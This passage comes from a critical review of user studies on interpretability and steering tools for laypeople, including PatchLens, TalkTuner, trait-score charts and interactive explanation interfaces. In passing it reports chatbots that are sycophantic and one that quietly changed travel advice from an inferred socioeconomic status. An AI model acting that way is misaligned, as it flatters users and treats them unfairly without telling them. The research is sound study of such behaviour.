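For the main study, Lincroft and colleagues recruited people online who had no formal AI background but were at least moderately interested in how AI language tools work. They randomly assigned each person to PatchLens or Transformer Explainer, which runs the small model GPT-2 on text that users can edit and shows diagrams of the model's parts. After exclusions, 32 PatchLens users and 29 Transformer Explainer users remained. Transformer Explainer was a strong comparison because, in an earlier evaluation, its users had answered conceptual questions more accurately than people who read blog posts or watched videos.

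The PatchLens group followed a tutorial with nine units and 18 prepared prompts. Both groups then took the same 13-question test, with four options per question, and rated how well they could explain nine topics. One question asked how a model produces a four-sentence answer. (It produces one token at a time and runs again after each.) Another asked what it means when a model writes that it is "99% sure" of something false. (The figure is generated text, like the rest of the sentence.)

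| | PatchLens | Transformer Explainer |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 32 | 29 |
| Average correct answers, out of 13 | 7.44 | 8.66 |
| Share of answers correct | 57% | 67% |
| Average self-rated understanding, out of 5 | 3.45 | 3.30 |
| People who wrote a prompt from scratch | 21 | 1 |
| Median mental demand, from 0 to 10 | 7 | 8 |

PatchLens users answered an average of 1.22 fewer questions correctly than Transformer Explainer users, with a 95% interval from 2.78 fewer to 0.34 more. The results are compatible with no difference, and also with a lead for Transformer Explainer of more than a fifth of the test. A PatchLens lead of more than about a third of a question is unlikely. Showing that the tools teach equally well would have required an interval containing only differences too small to matter.

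With 61 participants, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2.20 questions and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one, so a real difference of one question would usually have gone undetected. Halving the width of the interval would take about four times as many participants.

The estimate also depends on who is in the sample. Lincroft and colleagues excluded six people, four of whom had kept changing their answers about their AI background until they qualified for the study. When the researchers put all six back, the gap shrank from 1.22 questions to 0.54. The Transformer Explainer group was more interested in learning about AI at the start, which might have given it an advantage. But adjusting for two background differences between the groups widened the gap slightly, to 1.28. The Transformer Explainer group scored higher in every version of the analysis.

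### What a larger study of the same kind would miss

Participants weren't tested beforehand, so nobody knows how much either group learned. Of the 61 participants, 52 used generative AI at least several times a week, and some may have known many of the answers already. Random assignment makes it fair to compare the groups with each other, but it can't show whether both learned a lot or neither learned anything. More participants would have narrowed the interval, but still wouldn't have shown how much people learn from patching. Testing participants before and after would have helped, which is practical even with large groups. In *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), 162 students answered open questions about language models before and after a homework task in which they trained a small one.

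Both tools were interactive, and the study had no group that only read an explanation. PatchLens demonstrated next-word prediction through examples and used almost no technical vocabulary, while Transformer Explainer introduced embeddings, attention heads, weights and the settings that control how the program picks a word. If one group had clearly done better, the reason might have been patching, the choice of topics or the quality of the explanations.

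Lincroft and colleagues asked only about material that either tool could teach. This was fair, but it left out whatever only one tool offered. Someone who had never seen an activation could get all 13 questions right. The study tested whether a tool that includes patching is good for learning general facts about language models, and a textbook might work just as well for that. A tool for changing activations is more likely to help people predict the effects of changes or find the cause of an error, and the study measured neither.

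A better comparison would keep the tool and tutorial the same for both groups. One group would drag the cells, and the other would watch recordings of the same patches with the same explanations. Both groups would then predict the results of patches they had not seen, some on new sentences.

### How Lincroft and colleagues read the result

Lincroft and colleagues argue that the inconclusive score reflects the test's wording, since a person can learn an idea through examples and still fail a question that uses a technical term for it. They found one clear case after the study. A question about including labelled examples in a prompt mentioned the model's "weights" in three of its four options, including the correct one, but the PatchLens tutorial never used that word. Removing this question shrinks the gap by about a quarter, to 0.91 out of 12.

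The vocabulary explanation fits less well for two other topics that also contributed heavily to the gap, which were why models can take in only a limited amount of text and how generating an answer differs from looking it up. Their questions used mostly ordinary words, apart from "token", which PatchLens taught. Each topic also had only one question, so chance could easily have produced these gaps. The PatchLens group may have lost some points because they lacked vocabulary, but there is no good evidence that this hid a large gain in understanding.

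Lincroft and colleagues also conclude that PatchLens users struggled with the interface and Transformer Explainer users with the material. In written comments, about a third of PatchLens users described trouble finding or performing an action, compared with a tenth of Transformer Explainer users. Unfamiliar terms or missing background knowledge bothered 45% of Transformer Explainer users and only 9% of PatchLens users, but PatchLens users had encountered far fewer technical terms. And 38% of PatchLens users had trouble understanding what the rows, layers, cells or values on the screen meant, compared with 24% of the other group. The PatchLens grid shows the model's computation, so a person who doesn't know what a layer is has trouble with the material as well as the interface.

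The comments are weak evidence because PatchLens users wrote an average of 14 words per question, and the two researchers who sorted the comments agreed only moderately before discussing their differences. Lincroft and colleagues suggest that an unhelpful picture of the model might also explain an earlier experiment, in which scores on questions about language models fell after interactive tutorials. But scores also fell among people who had no tutorial, so the picture cannot be the whole explanation.

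One PatchLens user wrote about the drag-and-drop patch, "I don't think I got it to work". Lincroft and colleagues report how many prompts people ran but not how many patches they completed, so we don't know how common this was. Some of the PatchLens group may never have changed an activation. If so, their scores are even weaker evidence about the value of doing it.

The groups differed most clearly in how many prompts they wrote from scratch. PatchLens users wrote 78, and Transformer Explainer users wrote one. Many of the 78 copied the form of an example and changed its content. The tutorial had used a sentence about a favourite colour to show that the model has only the information in the prompt, and one user tried this with a favourite kind of pet. Another adapted an arithmetic exercise on false patterns to language, typing that cats are made up of small mice and having the model finish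 a similar sentence about dogs. Lincroft and colleagues conclude that people explore more when a tool has shown them what kind of question to ask.

These users were certainly applying a lesson to new cases, but the two tools differed in how much they encouraged this. Each PatchLens unit included a suggestion that users try a prompt of their own, and the tool's grid stays empty until someone enters one. Transformer Explainer opens with a sentence already in place, and nine of its 29 users never ran a prompt. Writing a prompt also changes the model's input without intervening on its internals, so people could do the same kind of experiment in an ordinary chat window.

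PatchLens users reported slightly less mental demand, the only statistically clear difference among the four measures of how people experienced the tools. The difference came mainly from ten PatchLens users who rated the demand below 7, compared with two in the other group. A lower rating might mean that the explanations were clearer or that the tutorial covered less difficult material, but the scores can't show which.

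The self-ratings are too coarse and too hard to compare with the scores to show that patching made anyone overconfident. If a rating of 1 counts as 0% and a rating of 5 as 100%, PatchLens users rated themselves about 5 percentage points above their scores on average, and the other group rated themselves about 10 points below. But this conversion is arbitrary, since someone who chooses 3 is not predicting a score of 50%. Fifteen people also gave all nine topics the same rating.

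### Changing the chatbot's picture of the user

Steering a chatbot may teach people different things than patching one, because they see the results in replies they care about. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes TalkTuner, which displays a chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The estimates come from classifiers that Chen and colleagues trained on the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B. If the display shows "female", the user can set "male" to 100%. The software then adds a vector to the activations in ten layers, and the chatbot answers again.

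Chen and colleagues trained one set of directions to read the dashboard's four attributes and another to change them. When they tried to change replies with the reading directions, they succeeded on 80% to 93% of test questions, depending on the attribute. With the second set they succeeded on 93% to 100%. When a user sets "male" to 100%, the dashboard therefore pushes the activations along a different direction from the one that produced the reading. Because the user appears to be correcting the number on the display, someone could use the dashboard for weeks without learning that the two directions differ.

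Nineteen people asked TalkTuner for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. Each person used a plain chatbot for one task, a version with the display for another, and a version with the display and the controls for the third. The pairing of tasks and versions varied between people. Nearly half found biased behaviour. One man asked for a ten-day itinerary in the Maldives, set his socioeconomic status to "low", and got an eight-day trip. Chen and colleagues had not expected this kind of bias, although in their own tests the same setting had led the chatbot to claim there were no direct flights to Hawaii.

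Discoveries like this are a benefit of giving people controls. The man learned that something the chatbot had inferred about him could affect its advice even though he had not mentioned money. To be sure that the setting caused the change, he would have needed to generate several itineraries at each setting, because a chatbot that picks its words partly at random may change the length of a trip anyway. He would also have needed to try a milder setting, since fixing an attribute at 100% may push the model further than any real conversation would.

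Chen and colleagues measured what people thought of the dashboard, how far they trusted the chatbot and whether they wanted control. Participants strongly wanted to see the chatbot's model of them (6.11 out of 7 on average) and to use the controls (6.00). The paper's accuracy figure, 78% after six exchanges, is how often the dashboard was right about users, so it doesn't measure how accurately they understood the chatbot. Chen and colleagues conclude that the dashboard can change people's mental models of AI, and the interviews partly support this. One participant had never thought that a chatbot would have "a model of you", but could have learned this from the display alone, before changing anything. Participants answered questionnaires after using the plain chatbot and after using the full dashboard, but not in between, so the ratings cannot separate the effect of the controls from that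 of the display.

### Sliders for preferences, features and style

Bo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Chatbots*, compared three ways of steering a chatbot towards a user's preferences, such as luxury or budget options. In SELECT, the user sets the steering strength with a slider. In CALIBRATE, the user chooses between pairs of replies generated at different strengths, and the software adjusts the strength after each choice. In LEARN, the user doesn't compare replies. The software estimates from each message how dissatisfied the user is and which direction they want, then changes a stored value and shows it on the screen. Suppose a complaint about high prices gets a dissatisfaction score of 0.8, and the software multiplies that score by 0.5. A stored value of 0.5 towards luxury would then fall to 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1.

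Fourteen people tried all three designs. Bo and colleagues measured control, by how well the replies matched people's preferences, and satisfaction, by how people felt about the designs. Steering matched preferences better than prompting alone did, and people's preferred design depended on how much they valued control, ease of use and transparency.

The same three designs would also work well for testing understanding, because they differ in how directly people handle an internal quantity. SELECT users set it themselves, while LEARN users watch it change as they talk to the chatbot. Bo and colleagues could have shown all participants a new request and asked them to predict what the chatbot would recommend at a strength they had not tried. If SELECT users had predicted better than LEARN users, it would suggest that people learn something from setting the value that they don't learn from seeing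 it.

*Designing Intuitive Interfaces for Feature Steering of LLMs* comes closer to treating understanding as a goal. It describes an interface that lets laypeople strengthen or weaken features of Llama 3.1 8B, built on Ember, a service from the interpretability company Goodfire. Earlier interfaces had overwhelmed people with options. This one has simpler controls and shows the original and steered replies together, to help users build an intuition for how steering affects outputs. In user tests, laypeople got the most value from creating personas for particular tasks. The tests evaluated design decisions, including ways of building that intuition, but the abstract gives no score for the intuition itself. Even a high score would mainly show a functional mental model, because the interface was meant to teach people what a control does to the text, not how it does it.

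Users can learn from steering only if they can notice its effects, and there is good evidence that people do notice them. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), 190 people gave more than 7,000 ratings to text that researchers had steered towards six emotions. For five of the six, raters perceived a stronger emotion as the steering increased. Beyond a strength of about 0.15 on that method's scale, the text generally became harder to follow. The raters did not control the steering, and nobody asked them to explain or predict its effects.

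Participants in the DimSteer study most clearly learned about their own wishes. Mallavarapu and Gu asked them to write down what they wanted to change in a draft before they saw any sliders. Afterwards, 15 of the 16 disagreed that they would have thought to ask for the same changes in a prompt. One person wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable and found a slider labelled "Dissonance", a quality they had not known how to describe. Such discoveries are useful to a writer, but a good list of adjectives might have had the same effect. Since participants were already stopping to write before they used the sliders, Mallavarapu and Gu could easily have shown them the labels and asked what else in the text each slider would change.

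### Users with technical training

Researchers have skipped tests of understanding even with trained users, so the difficulty of the questions for beginners may not explain the omission. In *ConceptViz*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built a tool for finding and testing features in a language model. Their 12 participants were computer-science students who had taken part in language-model research, and all knew something about sparse autoencoders, the networks researchers use to find features. After 20 minutes of training, each student spent 20 minutes looking for the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a topic of their choice.

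An example from Li and colleagues shows how much such a tool could teach. A user finds two features that both respond to superheroes. One also responds to Harry Potter but not to Hercules or the Monkey King, Sun Wukong, so the user concludes that it represents characters from entertainment franchises rather than heroes in general. The user has tried to prove the label wrong, which people with a steering slider seldom do when they only want a better draft. The user learns what the feature represents by changing the input and checking whether the feature responds. The user steers the model earlier, to check that turning up the other feature makes it name superheroes.

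Li and colleagues hoped the tool would help researchers build more accurate mental models of features, and evaluated it with questionnaires and interviews. Students gave the steering view 4.58 out of 5 for letting them observe a feature's effect on the output, and the tool as a whole 4.33 for being easy to learn. Li and colleagues did not report a score for whether the students chose the right feature or could predict what it would do. They acknowledge that the ratings may not reflect the difficulties novices would have.

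Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, similarly criticise the ConceptViz study for not examining how steering affected users' mental models. They watched eight machine-learning researchers and engineers correct errors in CLIP, a model that matches images with descriptions. In one task, words written on a picture misled the model. In the other, replacing a man with a woman in a picture shifted the model's prediction of the person's job towards lower-status work. Participants first inspected the components that had contributed to each prediction, then received controls for turning them up or down.

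All eight participants corrected both errors. Seven had recognised the problem with the written words and all eight the gender bias, but Labarta and colleagues report that some corrections succeeded even though the participant had not identified the problem or the component responsible. This is less surprising given that the tool ranks components by a rough estimate of how far the model's score for the prediction would fall if the user switched each one off. The estimate is the component's activation multiplied by how steeply the score responds to it. A user who switches off components in that order after a wrong answer has a good chance of fixing the error without finding out what caused it.

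## Experiments in which users see internal readings but cannot change them

Two experiments from the MIT Media Lab tested the effect of seeing internal readings alone, which the TalkTuner study did not separate from the effect of changing them. *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025) showed people a chart of the traits their own chatbot was likely to have. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) showed people a chart during a conversation. The conversation charts brought people's judgements closer to the model's internal scores. It is much less clear that they brought those judgements closer to the chatbot's actual behaviour, because the researchers measured the judgements against the same scores that the charts displayed.

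### How an activation becomes a trait score

To build an empathy score, the researchers wrote five pairs of opposite instructions, one to respond with compassion and the other with detachment. The model answered 40 questions, such as how to support a friend who has lost a job, under each of the ten instructions, which produced 400 replies. A second language model rated the empathy in each reply, and the researchers discarded replies that did not fit their instruction. They computed a vector *v* from the remaining replies in the same way as for steering, by subtracting the average activation for detachment from the average for empathy.

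The researchers used this vector only to measure, not to steer. They took the activation *a* at the last token before the chatbot's reply and projected it onto *v*:

score = (*a* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖²

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the empathetic replies average (−1, 1) and the detached ones (−3, 0). Then *v* is (2, 1), its squared length is 5, and an activation of (1, 2) scores (2 + 2) / 5 = 0.8. The software then rescales the scores to run from −1 to 1. It divides positive scores by the highest score that deliberately extreme instructions produced, and negative scores by the absolute value of the lowest. The chart labels a result of 0.3 "empathetic" and a result of −0.3 "unempathetic".

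The formula does not guarantee that zero is neutral, though users will naturally read it that way. In the example, the average empathetic reply scores (−2 + 1) / 5 = −0.2, so the chart would label it "unempathetic". The average detached reply scores −1.2, so the score ranks the two correctly but puts both below zero.

### Guessing the traits of one's own chatbot

In the 2025 experiment, 80 people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would give emotional support. Before seeing any scores, they predicted where it would fall on eight scales, such as sycophantic (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth) to honest. Karny and colleagues treated the two ends of each scale as separate traits and compared the predictions with scores computed from the instructions. They left out "toxic", which no chatbot registered, and found that participants had misjudged 11 of the other 15 traits.

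People expected their chatbots to be less sycophantic and more empathetic, encouraging, honest and truthful than the scores indicated. Karny and colleagues call this an optimism bias, a description that fits the desirable traits better than the undesirable ones. Sycophancy was the only harmful trait that people underestimated. They predicted "unempathetic", "discouraging" and "hallucinatory" (prone to making things up) about right, and slightly overestimated "antisocial". The largest error was on a neutral trait, "serious". The total of 11 errors counts some mistakes twice, since a person who expects a funny chatbot and gets a serious one has misjudged both "funny" and "serious". Three of the eight scales account for six of the errors.

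Participants did have a sense of which designs would be more empathetic. Their predictions correlated with the scores at 0.68 for empathy, and positively for every trait. They mostly misjudged the level of the scores, which is the scores' least dependable aspect. Karny and colleagues noticed that short instructions produced more extreme scores than long ones with the same meaning, so someone who wrote at length could appear to have overestimated the chatbot's empathy. They also acknowledge that the rating scale, with only five steps in each direction, may have made predictions look more extreme than people intended. The hallucination score was weak, since the level of hallucination the researchers requested explained only 34% of the variation in the score, compared with 73% to 90% for empathy and four other traits.

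After making their predictions, 42 participants saw the chart and the rest saw a list of definitions. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat and could rewrite their instructions. People with the chart wrote about as many versions as people without it (1.64 against 1.58) and ended up with similar chatbots. The chart group reported more trust in the chatbot afterwards (5.60 out of 7 against 5.13). But trust had changed by a similar amount in both groups since before the chart appeared, so the chart may not have caused the whole gap.

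In MIT's *3 Questions* (2026), an interview about the research, Pataranutaporn concludes that transparency alone is not enough. The experiment supports this conclusion for design choices. It could not test whether the chart improved people's predictions, because participants predicted the traits only before seeing it. In the final questionnaire, participants reported how well they *thought* they could predict unintended behaviour, and the chart made no difference to their answers.

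### Following a chatbot through a conversation

The 2026 experiment also collected ratings after people saw the chart. Its 246 participants talked to a conventional assistant and a role-playing chatbot instructed to be bold and opinionated, in separate sessions. In each session, they read the chatbot's instructions, predicted its position on six scales, chatted with it for ten minutes, and rated its behavior. The first session served as a baseline, and nobody saw a chart. For the second, Karny and colleagues randomly assigned 81 people to see a list of definitions, 85 to see a static chart computed from the instructions alone, and 80 to see a chart that updated after every message. The updating chart also included a graph of each trait's history and cues highlighting the largest change.

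With *r* for a person's rating of a trait and *s* for the trait's score, both on the scale from −1 to 1, a participant's error was

error = √([(*r*₁ − *s*₁)² + … + (*r*₆ − *s*₆)²] / 6)

Squaring makes large misses count heavily. Someone who is off by 0.2 on five traits and by 1.4 on the sixth has an error of 0.6, which is close to the average in the first session. For the main comparison, Karny and colleagues used each trait's average score over the whole conversation.

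People with either chart had smaller errors than people without one (*d* = −0.36, or about a third of a standard deviation). If the errors follow a bell curve, roughly 64% of chart users did better than the average person without a chart. People with the updating chart had smaller errors than people with the static one, by a similar margin (*d* = −0.32), though the experiment can't show whether the updates, the graph or the cues were responsible. The charts helped mainly with the role-playing chatbot, whose scores changed more.

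People without a chart raised their ratings of their own ability to predict the chatbot by 0.41 points out of 7, although their errors had not shrunk, while chart users' ratings did not rise. Karny and colleagues conclude that the charts reduce overconfidence. This is plausible, but the rise was only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.046), and finding a significant change in one group but not the other does not establish that the groups differ.

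### When the person and the score disagree

Karny and colleagues describe the smaller errors as better "calibration", with error measured against the activation score. Because the charts display that score, some of the improvement may come from learning to read a chart. Chart users can learn what counts as 0.4 and where zero falls, which people without a chart cannot know. The effect was largest for predictions made before the chat (*d* = −0.49), when the chart was on the screen beside the rating form. Karny and colleagues treat that result mainly as a check that people understood the chart.

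Participant P224, who had the updating chart, asked the role-playing chatbot for advice on making friends and becoming an audiobook narrator. P224 looked at the chart but preferred to judge the replies directly, found the chatbot "very kind and empathetic", and gave it the highest possible empathy rating. The empathy score was negative on every turn and averaged −0.38. In the study's scoring, this is a miss of 1.38, which would have given P224 an overall error of 0.56 even with perfect ratings on the other five traits.

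Karny and colleagues acknowledge that the replies seem supportive on the surface, but conclude that P224 missed what the chart showed. They may be right, since people can mistake pleasant wording for real attention to their problem, but the score could also be wrong. Its zero point may be misplaced, or it may respond to the subject of a conversation as well as the chatbot's manner. When another participant, P146, asked about maximising contributions to a retirement account, the empathy score fell below zero, to −0.65, and stayed low for the next nine turns. In the researchers' simulations, messages written to make the same chatbot unempathetic lowered the score by only 0.12 on average. The score is based on a direction derived from replies about lost jobs and similar troubles, so it might well drop for a question about savings because the subject is not emotional.

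P146's case also supports the score. This participant had the static chart, which showed mild empathy throughout, but found the chatbot "incredibly robotic and uncaring" and rated it accordingly. That rating, based on the text rather than the chart, matched the score.

The first session gives a more general reason to doubt the scores. After ten minutes of conversation, people's ratings were further from the scores than their predictions had been. The average error rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the role-player. Karny and colleagues infer that people cannot work out a model's internal state from its replies. However, reading the replies should have helped if the scores described them well.

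### The case for the scores

Karny and colleagues argue that chart users could not simply have copied the answer, because they had to judge the whole conversation and not a single turn. One result supports this argument: the updating chart did not significantly beat the static chart when the researchers compared ratings with the final score, where its advantage should have been clearest if people had copied the last reading they saw. Still, the history graph let users estimate a trait's average by eye, and people with the updating chart reported referring to it more when they made their ratings. Users could have estimated the average well this way without learning anything about how the model works.

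The researchers also validated the scores before the experiment. For each trait, they had a language model write 100 sets of instructions at ten levels of intensity, and the requested level explained at least 90% of the variation in the score. Three people who read a sample of 60 instructions placed them within about one point of the intended level on average. This is good evidence that the scores track what the instructions ask for. In the experiment, though, the instructions stayed the same while the scores changed as the conversation went on, and the three raters had not judged any replies. The 90% figure also can't show whether zero is in the right place, because adding a constant to every score would leave the figure unchanged.

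In a further check using simulated conversations, messages designed to bring out a trait moved its score in the right direction, but some of the changes were tiny. For example, messages meant to make the assistant sycophantic raised its sycophancy score by 0.06. The check again compared scores with what the messages were meant to do, not with anyone's judgment of the replies.

Karny and colleagues chose activations over ratings of the text because activations might reveal sycophancy that a model's reply does not show. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) suggests that whether activations work better than text depends on the model. Classifiers that used activations detected sycophancy 15.2% better than text-only methods in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, but 8.7% worse in another model, Falcon-H1R.

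Even where activations contain extra information, one score per trait may not capture it. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied the same Llama model that the 246-person experiment used. They trained one classifier on cases where the model gave in over a fact and another on cases where it gave in over an opinion. The classifiers scored 0.91 and 0.92 on their own kind of case, where 0.5 is chance, but only 0.61 and 0.70 on the other kind. A user watching a single sycophancy reading could therefore miss one kind of sycophancy.

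The charts are also based on the assumption that a trait and its opposite lie on one line. Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built an altruism score in the same way for another model and found that instructions to be selfish produced about the same score as no instructions. One explanation they offer is that selfishness lies in a different direction from altruism. If empathy works similarly, a low reading may mean only that the chatbot is not being especially warm, not that it is unempathetic.

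### A standard outside the chart

Trained raters who had not seen the scores could judge the replies in P224's conversation. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had experts, crowdworkers and language models assess 200 supportive conversations. The experts agreed with one another more than crowdworkers agreed with the experts, so P224's opinion alone shouldn't be used to judge the replies either. But the experts' median agreement was only 0.58, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They agreed more about whether a reply encouraged the other person to say more (0.69) than about whether it demonstrated understanding (0.43), so raters should judge specific behaviours rather than empathy as a whole. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a measure of sycophancy that its developers have validated psychometrically.

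Ratings of a model's text can also mislead, because the text doesn't always match the model's choices. Sun and Zhang showed this by having their model play games for money. When they added the altruism vector, the model's words and choices changed together, and its average gift from a $100 stake rose from $15 to as much as $55. A forgiveness vector made its replies sound more forgiving but made its choices less forgiving in several games.

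Where the trait allows it, the best test would therefore be to have participants predict the chatbot's choices. Baez and colleagues' procedure for sycophancy would suit this: a chatbot corrects a false claim, the user objects, and the chatbot either gives in or holds its position. Participants from all three groups could talk to a chatbot as before, then predict with every chart switched off whether it would give in on new claims. If chart users predicted this better, they would have learned something about the chatbot, but if they were better only at matching the scores, they would have learned just to read the chart.

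### Reading compared with changing

*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) lists 11 interfaces to model internals and classes only three as meant for lay users: TalkTuner and the two charts described here. None of the experiments with these three gave two groups the same information and compared what people learn from reading a score with what they learn from changing it. This comparison would be fairly easy to run. The vector used to compute a trait score can also steer the model, so the researchers could show both groups the scores and give one group a slider beside each score.

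People in the group without sliders could still experiment on the chatbot by changing its input and watching an internal reading. P229, who had the updating chart, asked the chatbot nine questions, on subjects from national politics to retirement savings, and noted which ones made the scores swing most. P229 had predicted an empathy level of 0.4 and finished with a rating of −0.4, close to the average score of −0.46. Using sliders would have to teach people something they can't learn this way.

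## Comparisons of interactive and static explanations of AI

Researchers have compared interactive and static versions of ordinary AI explanations more often than of model internals. In these experiments, one group can change something on the screen, such as an applicant's test score, while another sees a fixed display. Most of these experiments can't separate the effect of control from the effect of information, because the interactive display also gives people more information. The experiment that came closest to giving both groups the same information found no gain in understanding from control, and the people who had control found the task more demanding.

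Suppose an algorithm scores applicants on grades and essays, and a static display shows 20 applicants with their scores. If the applicants with good grades also have good essays, nobody can tell from the display which of the two the algorithm rewards. A user with a slider can find out by raising the grades alone, but someone who watched a recording of this would find out too. If slider users then do better on a test than people with the static display, the reason may be that they saw the effect of changing only the grades, rather than that they moved the slider themselves.

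### An admissions algorithm with adjustable applicants

*Explaining Decision-Making Algorithms through UI* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2019) found a clear advantage for interactive explanations. In the study, 199 people recruited online tried to work out how an algorithm judged applicants to a master's programme. The algorithm used a weighted sum of 15 attributes to put each applicant in one of four categories, from "strong reject" to "strong accept". Two groups could change an applicant's attributes and see the resulting decision, while two others could only browse a fixed set of applicants. One group of each kind also saw a bar chart of how much each attribute had contributed. A fifth group saw only a list of the attributes.

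The quiz had 12 questions. Some asked what the algorithm would decide, and others asked which of two changes would help an applicant more. In three questions, Cheng and colleagues hid the names of the attributes so that people couldn't answer just by knowing that universities like good grades. The group with only the list averaged 4.6 correct answers.

| Average correct answers, out of 12 | Fixed applicants | Adjustable applicants |
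|---|---|---|
| Decision only | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| Decision and bar chart | 6.0 | 7.5 |

Cheng and colleagues estimate that the benefit of interactivity is about two questions. The group averages give a slightly smaller but still substantial benefit of 1.8 questions without the chart and 1.5 with it. The larger figure apparently comes from a regression that pooled the people who saw only the list with one of the static groups.

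It is much harder to say that control produced the higher quiz scores. People with adjustable applicants could create as many new cases as they wanted, including pairs that differed in a single attribute, while the static group without the chart had 20 applicants chosen at random. The people with adjustable applicants also spent over four minutes longer on the task. The quiz suited them too, since a question about whether to raise the verbal or the quantitative test score concerns a change they could make with the controls. The paper describes the recorded time as time spent "using the explanation interfaces to answer quiz questions", so the interface may have stayed open during the quiz, and some people may have read answers off the screen. The bar chart added 0.8 questions to scores in the static groups, where nobody could adjust the applicants, so information alone evidently helps.

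### Equalising the information

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, criticised earlier comparisons for this imbalance and designed an experiment to reduce it. They gave 64 students on technical courses, about half of them in computer science, 30 minutes to discover the dependencies in a classifier that sorted cases into two classes. The features were named only A to E, so the students could not use their knowledge of the world. A, B and C determined the class, while D and E were related to each other but did not affect it.

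Students read counterfactuals, which are small changes to a case that would flip the classifier's decision. A student chose one of ten cases, pressed a button and got ten counterfactuals. For example, one might raise A from 40 to 55 and change nothing else. Each feature had a slider. The higher it was set, the less likely the software was to alter that feature, except that the lowest setting excluded the feature altogether.

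One group had every slider fixed at zero, a second had the sliders set at random by the software before each new batch, and a third set them by hand. All three could request as many batches as they liked. Afterwards, the students said which features affected the class, predicted the class of new cases, and chose the edit most likely to change a new case's class.

| Average | Fixed | Randomised | User-controlled |
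|---|---|---|---|
| Objective understanding, out of 10 | 7.73 | 7.67 | 7.43 |
| Self-rated understanding, out of 7 | 4.27 | 3.52 | 3.05 |
| Mental demand | 10.09 | 12.43 | 14.61 |
| Frustration | 9.27 | 7.90 | 12.76 |
| Cases selected plus batches requested | 63 | 99 | 124 |

Students with control explored about twice as much as those with fixed settings and learned no more. They also reported the most frustration and the most mental demand. (The paper's breakdown of the understanding score must contain a mistake, because it gives an average of 2.45 for a part with only two questions, so the total is the safer figure.)

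With about 21 students in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The averages and their spread give a 95% interval of about −1.3 to +0.8 points for the effect of user-controlled rather than randomised settings. Control might therefore raise scores by half a point, but a benefit as large as the one Cheng and colleagues found, roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points on a ten-point test, looks unlikely in this setting.

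The lack of a gain is more striking because students with control could run a very good experiment. They could exclude A, B and C together and ask for counterfactuals. With only D and E left to change, the software should find almost nothing and show an error message, which would come close to answering the main question in one step. The random settings excluded each feature 15% of the time, so they would exclude all three only about once in 300 requests. Students with control excluded features in 33% of the available settings, against 14% under randomisation, but Kölmel and colleagues don't report which combinations they tried. They suspect that students were mostly reducing the number of things they had to think about. If so, the students could have run this experiment but didn't know it was worth running.

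Students rated their own understanding significantly higher with fixed settings than with user control. Kölmel and colleagues suggest that people with less control had an illusion of understanding. But the fixed group scored at least as well as the others, so its ratings were not obviously inflated. The statement that students rated, about "the application's algorithm", was also ambiguous. Someone who had spent half an hour adjusting sliders might have taken it to mean the program that searches for counterfactuals rather than the classifier.

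The result is limited evidence about tinkering with internals, because the sliders changed how the software generated explanations, not the classifier or its inputs. Students had to learn how the explanation software worked in order to investigate the classifier. A steering slider acts on the model itself, so its effects might be more informative. It could also bring the same burden, because users of DimSteer or PatchLens must work out what the control does before they can learn anything from it.

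The groups also did not see exactly the same information. Students with fixed settings saw less varied counterfactuals, and the random settings produced different counterfactuals from the ones students chose. Some laboratory psychologists match the information more closely by replaying one person's choices to another.

### Displays that people prefer

Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) found in *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations* that an interactive display can provide more information than a static one without improving scores. They showed 80 people how an algorithm had priced car insurance for a fictional customer, using a card for each factor that raised or lowered the price. Half the participants could also sort the cards and open pages showing what the customer would have paid with, for example, a different car.

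People with these options were more satisfied (4.53 out of 6, against 4.11 for people without them). But they judged slightly fewer statements about the explanation correctly (14.68 of 22, against 15.13), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bove and colleagues let everyone keep the interface open during the quiz, so poor memory can't account for the result. A more likely reason is that many statements concerned things the basic cards already showed, such as whether a factor had affected Marianne's price. The extra pages gave information about other prices, which people hardly needed for the quiz. Cheng and colleagues had asked about the effects of changes, and being able to make changes should help most with such questions.

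Bove and colleagues also tested adding text that explained how the pricing system worked and why each factor mattered. This raised the average from 14.34 to 15.49. The increase fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.06), but it was larger than the change the sorting and extra pages produced, and readers did not have to operate anything to benefit.

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, measured whether people made better decisions with interactive explanations than with static ones. Participants saw an AI's prediction while they predicted whether defendants would reoffend or break the terms of their release, or guessed someone's profession from a short biography. The static version marked in colour what had pushed the prediction up or down. The interactive version let people edit the defendant's details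 or delete words from the biography and see how the prediction changed. It also listed the numerical weight of each feature, which the static version did not show.

People with the interactive version were more likely to call the AI's help useful in the two tasks about defendants, but their decisions were not reliably better. The accuracy of their decisions is an indirect test of understanding, because the AI was right on only about two-thirds of ordinary defendant cases. Someone could know the AI's rule perfectly and still be unable to tell which defendants it was wrong about.

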